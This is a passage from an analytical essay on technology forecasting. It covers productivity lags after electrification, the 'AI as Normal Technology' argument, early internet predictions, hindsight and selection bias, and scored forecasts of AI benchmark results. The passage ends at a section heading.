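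Official statistics may have missed some of the productivity gains. David points out that owning a personal computer could cost an organisation ten times the purchase price, and much of the difference paid for training and reorganisation, which national accounts usually don't count as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson modelled this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). If a firm of 100 people assigns ten of them to redesign how it works, and sells 10% less as a result, its measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten are building something useful. When the redesign starts to work, output rises, and measured productivity overstates the improvement because the statistics never counted the earlier work as an input. On a graph, the line dips before it climbs, like a J. *The Productivity J-Curve* estimates that, after counting the hidden investment linked to computers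 and software, American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. The estimate relies on share prices to measure that investment, and share prices can be wrong.

Mismeasurement explains only part of the slowdown in labour productivity. David reports that the economy's shift towards services, whose output is hard to measure, accounted for no more than about 12% of it. He thinks there was some truth in all three popular explanations: bad statistics, overselling and a slow transition.

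The theory can also be hard to test, because a technology in the middle of its lag can look the same in the statistics as one that will never amount to much. An enthusiast can therefore go on saying "wait" indefinitely. David recognised this, and wrote that the electric motor showed only that it was too soon to be disappointed with computers, not that a surge had to come. American labour productivity growth had returned to nearly 2% a year by the end of the 1990s, but he reported that many economists were waiting to see whether it would last.

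### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known modern version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish three stages: AI methods improve, developers turn them into useful products, and people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. Methods may improve quickly, they argue, but the last stage can go only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. Electrified factories are one of their examples. They expect this stage to take decades for AI, and to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

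They also warn against reading too much into the number of users. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Similarly, more American factories had electric motors than had reorganised around them.

Unchanged productivity figures would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not forecasting that AI will matter little, or people who expect a sudden transformation in a few years. The two sides disagree about what limits the last stage. If it is the time people need to trust a system, assign responsibility for its mistakes and reorganise their work, the comparison with factories is a good one. But unlike an electric motor, an AI system that can write software and plan a project may be able to do part of the reorganisation that used to cause the delay. This is the biggest weakness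 in the analogy, and we cannot tell from the history of electricity how much it matters.

The history suggests looking first at the companies that make the technology. General Electric used motors in groups at its own works before most of its customers did, and its salesmen could then point to the results. AI companies are in a similar position because they use their own products, know more than anyone about how to use them, and have few old systems to protect. If AI changes how much people can produce, the change should show up in those companies and in software firms well before it shows up in national figures.

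### What a sceptic in 1900 could have known

If electricity had raised output by 25% by 1900 in factories that made 5% of American manufactured goods, national manufacturing output would have risen by 1.25%. Over ten years, that would have been about an eighth of a percentage point a year, too little to detect in the statistics. A sceptic who said that electricity had done little for American industry would therefore have been right.

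A sceptic who went on to conclude that electric power would never do much was wrong, and had less excuse. Engineers were already discussing clear headroom, cranes and better layouts in 1895, and Crocker had collected reports of 20 to 30% gains by 1901. The evidence was in a few factories and in the proceedings of technical societies. A visitor to Vauclain's locomotive works could have seen why the gains were large, why most factories did not have them yet, and that the obstacles were not permanent.

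So the lag can explain why people failed to notice an economic transformation that had not yet happened, but only part of why they failed to predict it. It does not explain mistakes about the technology itself. The committee that thought an aircraft gas turbine would be far too heavy and the modellers who expected solar panels to stay expensive made errors that did not depend on how quickly factories reorganised.

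### Whether the lag is getting shorter

If each new technology takes effect faster than the last, a forecaster who applies the electric motor's forty-year lag to AI will predict its effects far too late. At first sight, computers spread faster than electric motors. Motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory power. Computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment made almost the same climb in 18 years, from 1979 to 1997, though David had to extrapolate the last five.

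David did not accept this comparison, because the computer figures allow for improvements in quality and the motor figures don't, and because the relevant motors were those driving the machines. Those motors' share of factory power grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, about as fast as the computers' share, which grew by 26.4% a year. Prices also fell at similar rates, by about 7.0% a year for electricity between 1899 and 1948 and 7.9% for computer services between 1987 and 1993.

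The lag was shorter in countries that started later. British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s, although Britain had been slower to build large power stations. David and Wright argue that later adopters can copy a working system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. In Japan, factory electrification was more complete by 1930 than in the United States, partly because many small factories had never used steam and went straight from hand work to electric motors. Small Japanese match manufacturers survived competition from a Swedish trust in the 1920s by buying machines that small motors could drive.

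Companies that adopt AI are latecomers in one sense, because they already have the computers, networks and digital records that earlier companies spent decades installing. They can start using a model without a new building, and its maker can improve it without replacing any equipment. Customers also bought sooner than Cotra expected, and AI companies' revenue in 2025 was nearly twice Cotra's forecast. The lag is therefore likely to be shorter for the first step, buying and trying the technology.

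The evidence is much weaker for the second step. Revenue figures do not show whether a customer has reorganised around AI or added it to the old way of working. To find out, researchers would have to compare individual firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, as the North Carolina study did for electricity. If the lag is shortening, the firms that have reorganised should already be pulling ahead of those that have only bought the software.

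## The view that hindsight creates much of the pattern

The four explanations so far all assume that people living through these transformations tended to expect too little. Much of the popular evidence for this consists of embarrassing quotations that people collected after they knew how things had turned out. If that selection produced the pattern, there may be much less to explain.

The internet is a good case for checking this view because hundreds of people published dated predictions about it in the 1990s, researchers later gathered thousands of those predictions, and we know what happened next.

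### Three famous sceptics

Newsweek printed Clifford Stoll's column "The Internet? Bah!" in its 27 February 1995 issue. The 1995 Blog's *Classic off-target essay appeared 20 years ago* (2015) calls it "something of an online cult classic". Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, mocked the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the network. Two of his reasons, recorded in Elon University's archive of early internet predictions, were that there was no trustworthy way to send money online and that the internet had no salespeople. Like Ken Olsen on office computers, he assumed that these gaps would remain.

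Clifford Stoll later called his Newsweek column about the internet his "1995 howler", according to Houston Press, which still credits him with spotting a serious problem when he complained that the internet was an ocean of unedited data. In *Silicon Snake Oil*, his book of the same year, he also argued that the network could not keep doubling every year, because everyone on Earth would be connected by 2003. He was right, and most people were still offline in 2003, but that prediction is rarely quoted.

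Robert Metcalfe, co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, wrote in December 1995 that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". Elon University quotes his remark that nearly all other predictions for 1996 assumed continued exponential growth. Metcalfe predicted a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users would lose a billion hours of service. In the largest outage of 1996, at the online service AOL, users lost 118 million hours. In April 1997 he told a mailing list of network engineers that he had been wrong and had eaten the column, though he added "I stand by my story" (Metcalfe 1997). Writers often group him with the people who underestimated the internet, but he expected so many people to use it that it would break.

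The third famous quotation is genuine, unlike the remark about five computers attributed to Thomas Watson. In June 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that the internet's growth would slow drastically, because most people have nothing to say to each other, and that by about 2005 it would be clear that its economic impact had been "no greater than the fax machine's". Snopes traced the quotation to the technology magazine Red Herring after readers had credited it to another publication.

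Krugman (1998), *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, contains one of the century's best-known underestimates of technology, but its main argument, which is much less well known, is that forecasters expect too much of technology. Krugman called *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurist Herman Kahn, "a perfect example of overly optimistic economic forecasting".

Krugman also predicted that American productivity would drop sharply in 1998 and that within ten years the phrase "information economy" would sound silly. Econlib (2014) quotes him admitting that he had doubted the coming productivity boom, "and I was wrong, OK?" BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* calls the line about having nothing to say a total failure but defends the line about the economy. The quotation is still partly in dispute nearly a generation later, despite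 its bluntness, because nobody agreed in 1998 on how to measure the economic impact of a fax machine.

### What the public told pollsters

This kind of collecting affects opinion polls less, because pollsters ask a whole sample and publish all the answers. In April 1994 the Harris Poll asked 1,255 American adults about the "information superhighway", a common name for the coming network. According to *Five facts about what people think about the 'Information Superhighway'*, only 34% had heard of it. Of those, 61% thought it was a good idea and 8% thought it was a bad one.

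Times Mirror Center's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations*, based on interviews with 4,005 people in 1995, reports that just 3% of Americans had ever used the World Wide Web. Among people who went online at all, 32% said they would miss it "a lot" if they lost it, compared with 63% of computer users asked about their computers, 58% of newspaper readers and 40% of people with a CD-ROM drive. A publisher deciding between CD-ROMs and websites that year could have read the survey and sensibly chosen CD-ROMs.

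In 1998, many people who were not online still felt they could do without the internet. *The Internet Circa 1998* (Fox, 2007) reports, from the Pew Research Center's archives, that 57% of them worried "not at all" about missing out and another 22% "not very much". By then 41% of adults were using the internet, up from 23% in 1996. Brookings puts the share of Americans who had ever used it at 18% in the mid-1990s and 64% about five years later.

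Few of those answers were forecasts, though they look short-sighted now. The people in the Times Mirror survey were describing, probably accurately, a slow service with few shops or newspapers. A pensioner in 1998 could have expected the internet to change banking completely and still not have worried about missing out on it. Respondents were not asked how much the internet would change the country, so their answers are better evidence of what they noticed than of what they predicted.

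### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

While Stoll and Krugman underestimated the internet, the telecommunications industry made the much more expensive mistake of overestimating its growth. By the late 1990s, people widely believed that internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, looked for the source of the claim. In *off-topic*, a message to network engineers, he reported finding it in a US Department of Commerce paper of April 1998 (Odlyzko, 2010). The department attributed it to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, but had taken it from a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited UUNET's Mike O'Dell. In another message that week, Odlyzko explained that O'Dell and a colleague had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, whereas the department presented the claim as a statistic about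 traffic on the whole internet.

Anyone with the figures could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. The US government had funded the main American network until the end of 1994 and measured it well, so researchers knew that it then carried about 15 terabytes a month. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* calculates that doubling every three months would have increased traffic 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. Even with a generous estimate of 500 million users, each would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

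*The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) had already put the true growth rate of traffic at about 100% a year, or one doubling. Over the four years from 1997 to 2000, one doubling a year multiplies traffic by 16, while four doublings a year multiply it by 65,536. Traffic from the United States to a Swiss academic network that published its figures grew by a steady 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001.

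The myth had some basis, since internet traffic did double every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996. People then treated that rate as permanent. Ajeya Cotra made the opposite mistake with AI, relying on a long-run average when the most recent year was the better guide. The telecoms companies would have done better with the long-run average, since traffic had also been doubling yearly in the early 1990s. A rule of trusting the recent trend would therefore have helped Cotra but misled the telecoms companies.

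Some of the people who repeated the claim stood to gain from it. James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited the rapid doubling to financial analysts when discussing results for the third quarter of 2000, as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand. A real shortage would have made companies like his a great deal of money. But Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, repeated a version of the claim too, and he did not have the obvious motive of shares to sell. Coffman and Odlyzko, in *Growth of the Internet*, connect the belief to the surge of investment in telecommunications, and date the crash of 2000 to when investors realised that the capacity in place and under construction far exceeded the traffic.

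Coffman and Odlyzko described the internet's growth as much faster than that of any other network, and in 1998 they expected American data traffic to overtake voice calls by about 2002. Even this bold forecast was a small fraction of what investors believed.

### How typical the quotations were

Two projects at Elon University tried to collect past predictions about the internet without starting from the famously wrong ones. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, both were modeled on political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool's 1983 study of old forecasts about the telephone.

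Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, analysed 244 predictions printed in the press, mostly between 1993 and 1995. Most were that the internet would transform society, the economy, schools or the professions. The doubters were mostly journalists, who added a sceptical line to a story to balance a visionary's quotation. In a 1993 editorial, for instance, the Washington Post wrote that any transformation was "many years, and perhaps decades, away". Stoll was therefore unusual among the people Newsweek and its rivals quoted on the subject.

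A few of the enthusiasts gave numbers that can be checked. Nicholas Negroponte guessed that a billion people would be connected by 2000, which was at least twice the real figure if Odlyzko's 500 million was generous. Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, predicted in 1994 that there would be 300 million users by the end of the decade, which was about right or slightly low.

Book and Frontani also noted that almost nobody mentioned advertising, only one person mentioned junk email, and nobody predicted that email would hurt the postal service or that online shopping would enrich parcel companies. These gaps fit Rosenberg's argument about unknowable uses better than they fit a general tendency to guess low, because the same people were predicting the end of shops, schools and national television networks.

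The second project, Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*, is much larger, with more than 4,200 statements made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. It is still not a fair sample of opinion. The researchers began with a list of 200 "Internet personalities", and Elon University acknowledges that people who wrote whole books of predictions, such as Bill Gates and Negroponte, are slightly over-represented. Book and Frontani relied heavily on Wired, a magazine for enthusiasts. People who thought the internet would not matter had little reason to write about it and were unlikely to become internet personalities. The two collections are evidence that published opinion leaned towards transformation, but not of what bankers, teachers or government ministers privately assumed.

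Neither project graded its predictions. Book and Frontani thought most of them were worded too vaguely to measure, and Elon University considered it too early to grade them. That left people free to browse the archive for entertainment. New Statesman (2016) printed a selection of predictions and sent readers to the archive to look for other "weird and wonderful" ones. Its selection included a hope of Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, that his daughter would find a roll-up colour screen in her cereal packet. People do retell overestimates, but usually as jokes, whereas they use underestimates to argue about the present.

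### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiments on hindsight bias, in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In the first, students read a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn how it ended. Four other groups each read it with a different ending, only one of which was true. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the events in the passage.

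| Outcome | Probability from students not told the ending | Probability from students told that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Whichever ending the students received, they thought it had been more likely than the uninformed group did. Some of that shift might be reasonable, because if the British won, they presumably had advantages that the passage left out. So Fischhoff then asked people who knew the ending to answer as they would have without it, and then to estimate how other students who did not know it had answered. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability, and most seemed unaware that it had influenced them.

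Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the chances of various diplomatic outcomes. Later, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the outcomes they believed had happened.

Anyone who reads Stoll's column today is like the students who knew the ending. Online shopping seems to have been the obvious outcome, and Stoll seems obtuse for missing it. Hindsight bias could easily make a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong look foolish.

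Hindsight bias does not explain why the foolish forecasts should all be too low, since it makes failed technologies look bound to fail and their backers look gullible. It can also hide underestimates. If people wrongly remember having seen the internet coming, some who dismissed it in 1995 will now sincerely deny having done so, and their mistakes will be missing from the record. To explain why the record is lopsided, one has to look at which technologies people ask about.

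### Correct dismissals that nobody retells

Suppose critics judged 100 new technologies, and 20 of them eventually succeeded. The counts below are invented.

| | Technology succeeded | Technology failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics dismissed it | 8 | 56 | 64 |
| Critics expected success | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the critics' 32 mistakes, 24 were overestimates. They were right seven times out of eight when they dismissed something, but only a third of their favourites succeeded, so on this record they should have been more sceptical.

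A writer who studies how people judged important technologies will start with the 20 successes. The judgments of those 20 include eight mistakes, all of them underestimates. Quoting people more carefully would not fix this, because nobody can have been wrong to expect success from a technology that succeeded. This is a selection effect, a false pattern that arises because only some cases are remembered.

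Lists of people who underestimated the transistor, the telephone, the computer and the internet are much easier to find than lists of people who were rightly unimpressed by Concorde or the satellite telephone network that Motorola backed. The few skeptics who get credit for doubting a failed technology usually get it only after a bankruptcy.

Selection can also make past forecasters look too optimistic. Krugman looked for an example of excessive optimism and found Kahn's book, which predicted a 30-hour working week and 13 weeks of annual holiday. Two honest writers could in this way each collect real quotations and reach opposite conclusions about human nature.

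### Amara's law

Many technologists reconcile the two kinds of mistake with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a California think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his remark to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, could not establish when or where Amara made it, and reports that colleagues suggested the 1960s or 1970s. The idea is older in any case. In 1965 the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten, and called this "a modern maxim", which suggests it was already in circulation.

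The law has a plausible mechanism. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) suggests that excited people forget the mundane reasons why new technologies have little immediate effect, and also overlook how consequences compound. A single linear forecast can be too high at first and too low later. If a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, an enthusiast who expects it to grow by 10 a year will forecast 11 after one year, when the true figure is 2, and 51 after five years, when it is 32. The true figure overtakes the forecast in the sixth year, and by the tenth it is 1,024 against a forecast of 101.

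Dave Chalk, described in Book and Frontani's collection as an industry expert, may have overestimated online shopping in the short run and underestimated it in the long run. He predicted that 5% of American retail purchases would be online by the end of the 1990s, and also that the internet would "never replace shopping trips". The US Census Bureau put the online share at about 1% at the end of 2000, so his first prediction was several times too high. By 2025 the share was about 16%. Whether that refutes his second prediction depends on what he meant by "replace", since people still go to shops.

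The law has two weaknesses. It doesn't specify how long the short run or the long run is, so a believer can answer any disappointment by saying that the long run hasn't arrived. The diffusion lag explanation has the same problem. People also tend to apply the law to technologies that lasted. Airships and undersea cities had many enthusiasts in the short run, but people didn't go on to underestimate their long-run effects.

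To test Amara's law, researchers would need the same forecasters to give numbers for the same technology at two horizons, say two years and fifteen years. They would have to choose the technologies before anybody knew which would succeed, and keep the failures in the sample. If Amara was right, the median two-year forecasts should mostly turn out too high and the median fifteen-year forecasts too low. It would also matter when forecasts switch from too high to too low, because without knowing that, nobody can use the law to decide how to react to a new technology in its third year. No test of this kind seems to exist.

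### Scoring old forecasts

Kahn's book can be scored almost fairly because he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" by 2000, and a scorer can check every one, including the dull ones. Krugman did this in his fax-machine column. By his count, about a third had happened, mostly in information processing, and so had none of a further 25 that Kahn and Wiener thought less likely. The list included home computers, pocket phones and video recorders, and he could not think of an important technology since 1967 that it missed. In his view, Kahn and Wiener erred only by predicting too much.

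In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of judges score the same 100 forecasts. The panel judged fewer than half of them correct and on time. About 80% of the forecasts for computers and communications met that standard, well above any other field, and Albright linked this to the steady exponential improvement in the underlying components.

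These errors lean clearly towards overestimation, but the form of the list makes that almost inevitable, because a prediction that something will exist by 2000 is usually wrong only if the thing doesn't exist by then. Home computers became more important than Kahn and Wiener imagined, but the list counted them as one hit, equal to any other. A fixed deadline can also turn a late arrival into a failure. Kahn regarded house-cleaning robots as more or less certain by 2000, and Krugman counted them as a failure, but a robot vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002.

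Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues avoided some of this in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013) by comparing predicted dates with actual ones across forecasts from many documents. They found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Forecasts with short horizons and quantitative methods did best, and forecasts about computers and robotics did better than the rest. This is the best evidence that errors lean neither way. But events that have not happened yet have no actual date, and if scorers leave them out, they lose the most over-optimistic forecasts.

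In *Long-term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti studied predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Expert assessors rated the predictions' accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons. As with Kahn's list, a low score for a technology that was supposed to exist by 2020 mostly means that it had not arrived, so the misses probably tend to be overestimates, especially for hardware. The high overall score may also overstate the forecasters' skill, because armies fund much of the research they write about and can help make their own forecasts come true.

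Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) revisits eight topics on which the university and Pew had asked experts to imagine 2020. In one survey, 81% agreed that the internet would have made people more intelligent by then. In another, 72% expected it to make governments, businesses and other institutions much more efficient and responsive. Virtual reality spread more slowly than some had expected, and Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher who took part, was surprised by how slowly organisations changed. But the futurist Jamais Cascio said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on people's emotions. The experts overestimated the speed and benefits of change and underestimated its side effects, though they were volunteers rather than a random sample and the organisers chose which eight topics to revisit.

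Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this literature for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and was pessimistic about learning much from it. Most old forecasts of ten years or more are too vague to judge and came without probabilities. Scorers also rarely know how hard a forecast was. A 1967 prediction that cars would still have wheels in 2000 deserves no credit, but it would raise the average score. He concluded that the record was not good enough to tell whether people forecast well over such periods, so it is also not good enough to tell whether their forecasts generally lean in one direction.

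### A lean can be real even if the anecdotes exaggerate it

Selection explains a collection of funny quotations well, but it explains the solar projections much less well, because Way and colleagues reviewed thousands of them, not a memorable few. Solar power may have become a famous example because it beat its forecasts, and forecasters have overestimated other green technologies. But Meng and colleagues found the same underestimation in almost every energy technology they compared. The experiments on exponential growth do not rely on remembered quotations either, although the experimenters chose series for which a cautious answer is always too low.

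Incentives also make published predictions harder to judge. Time's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025) notes that technology companies sold the internet to consumers in utopian language. Promoters need investors and customers now, and most will never have to answer for a twenty-year forecast. Their claims fill the archives, so an average of all published predictions will lean high even if most people with nothing to sell were guessing low. Some sceptics had a financial interest too (Stoll had a book out), but there was far more money in optimism.

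Krugman's count, Albright's judges, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found better forecasts for computing and information than for other technologies, where most misses were things that came late or never came. A forecaster's estimate therefore depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely something is. High forecasts deserve a discount when the reference class is every technology that somebody once promoted. The discount should be smaller for a technology that has already improved steadily for years on a measure anyone can check, because the forecaster can see that improvement at the time, without hindsight. Internet traffic met that condition in 1998, and the investors who lost their money were right that it would grow but wrong about the growth rate by a factor of about eight a year.

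## What scored forecasts of AI show

Like forecasters of computing, forecasters of AI have a long series of measurements to extrapolate, an advantage most other forecasters lack. Researchers have tracked AI's progress for years on tests with public results. Since 2021, several groups have also collected dated, numerical forecasts of those results. They chose the questions before anyone knew the outcomes and kept all the answers, so they couldn't have selected only the embarrassing forecasts.

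### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money for accurate predictions. Entrants forecast the best score any AI model would have achieved on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
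| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The record on the MATH benchmark was 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. Forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 percentage points in a year, and it rose by 43. They had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025, and even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too optimistic. According to Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, the MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, meaning the forecasters had considered such results very unlikely.

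The MATH result depended heavily on the deadline, however. A single model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its makers published the score on the day the forecasts came due. If Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been nearly twice the true figure, and people might now cite the contest as an example of AI hype. The forecasters would still have been far too low at the next deadline, but when progress comes in jumps, the measured accuracy of a forecast can change greatly from one day to the next.

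Poor forecasters and the website's limits probably don't fully explain the errors. Hypermind, the website, limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result, but didn't think it would have included the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH record would be above 50% in 2026.

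Some useful evidence was available at the time. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. New tests often start with very low scores because their makers want them to be hard, and the best score to date can only rise. Somebody who had looked up a few old tests would have allowed for a leap, though the reader admitted to making this argument in hindsight.

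Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the contestants. The evidence came mostly from conversations. At least one person had told the group that created MATH that the test was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt challenged researchers to publish forecasts for the next year, and published his own.

That second round went much better. The record on MATH reached 69.6% by June 2023, slightly below Steinhardt's median. The MMLU record was somewhat above his median for that benchmark, and both were well within the expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did slightly better than Steinhardt. But the Hypermind forecasters again missed the MMLU score badly. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) recalls pointing out the previous summer that their median of 72.5%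 looked too low, because combining two already published methods should give about 74%.

One contestant skipped the MMLU question because they already knew how OpenAI's GPT-4 would score, many months before the public did. So some of what outsiders failed to foresee had already happened inside a company.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests about world events. They made predictions, tried to persuade one another and then revised their forecasts. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

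The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to results AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
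| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were closely related, since better language models raise all these scores together, so the table can be read as showing one large surprise measured four times. The chance of all four happening can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, so it was at most 2.3% according to the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% according to the specialists'. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about 3 in 100,000 for the superforecasters and about 2 in 1,000 for the specialists.

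In the first stage, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the MATH record in 2024 would be below 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks part of the problem was that they hadn't seen that result, which came out just before many of them submitted their forecasts. They later raised their estimates, and one of them cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress, but they still gave the eventual score less than a one in ten chance.

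Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture directly from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes and the specialists' was 0.60 million, about 30 and 60 times the actual figure of about 0.01 million.

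The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in all of these cases. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, so their better record on AI may come as much from enthusiasm for their subject as from understanding it. The superforecasters expected something closer to a moderate pace everywhere, as a person with one general idea of how fast technology moves would. That pace was too slow for software and too fast for carbon-capture machines.

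Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare disasters that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those questions. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, and there was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. These results don't support telling forecasters to be bolder in general.

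The institute also compared people's accuracy so far with their views on the danger of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so knowing who was right about the olympiad doesn't tell us much about whose view of the long-term danger to trust.

### People who already expected a transformation

Superforecasters are generalists, and many specialists in 2022 were cautious about AI. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest put similar questions to a much more excited group of 421 people, recruited mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These people should have been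 the most likely to overestimate AI.

The research group Epoch AI helped to analyse their forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | When forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
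| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the five tests were good. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The worst miss was on Cybench, partly because some forecasters wrongly assumed that companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores.

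The accuracy was also partly due to timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median after it was about 10% above. The survey could easily have shown a large underestimate if it had closed a few weeks earlier.

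The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. That error explains less than a quarter of the gap, because tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. Forecasters could also state a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it for each of the five tests, but only 58% did for revenue.

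These forecasters expected public concern about technology to grow more than fourfold, but it grew by about half. Some had thought that job losses or safety fears would make it rise sharply. Overrating both the technology and people's interest in it would have led them to overestimate revenue too, but they underestimated it. They predicted AI's capabilities more accurately than its revenue or the level of public concern.

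The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many people had argued, probably correctly, that models couldn't invent new kinds of weapon, but they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher rating by giving meaningful help to somebody with only basic training.

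People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did very slightly worse on the tests than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

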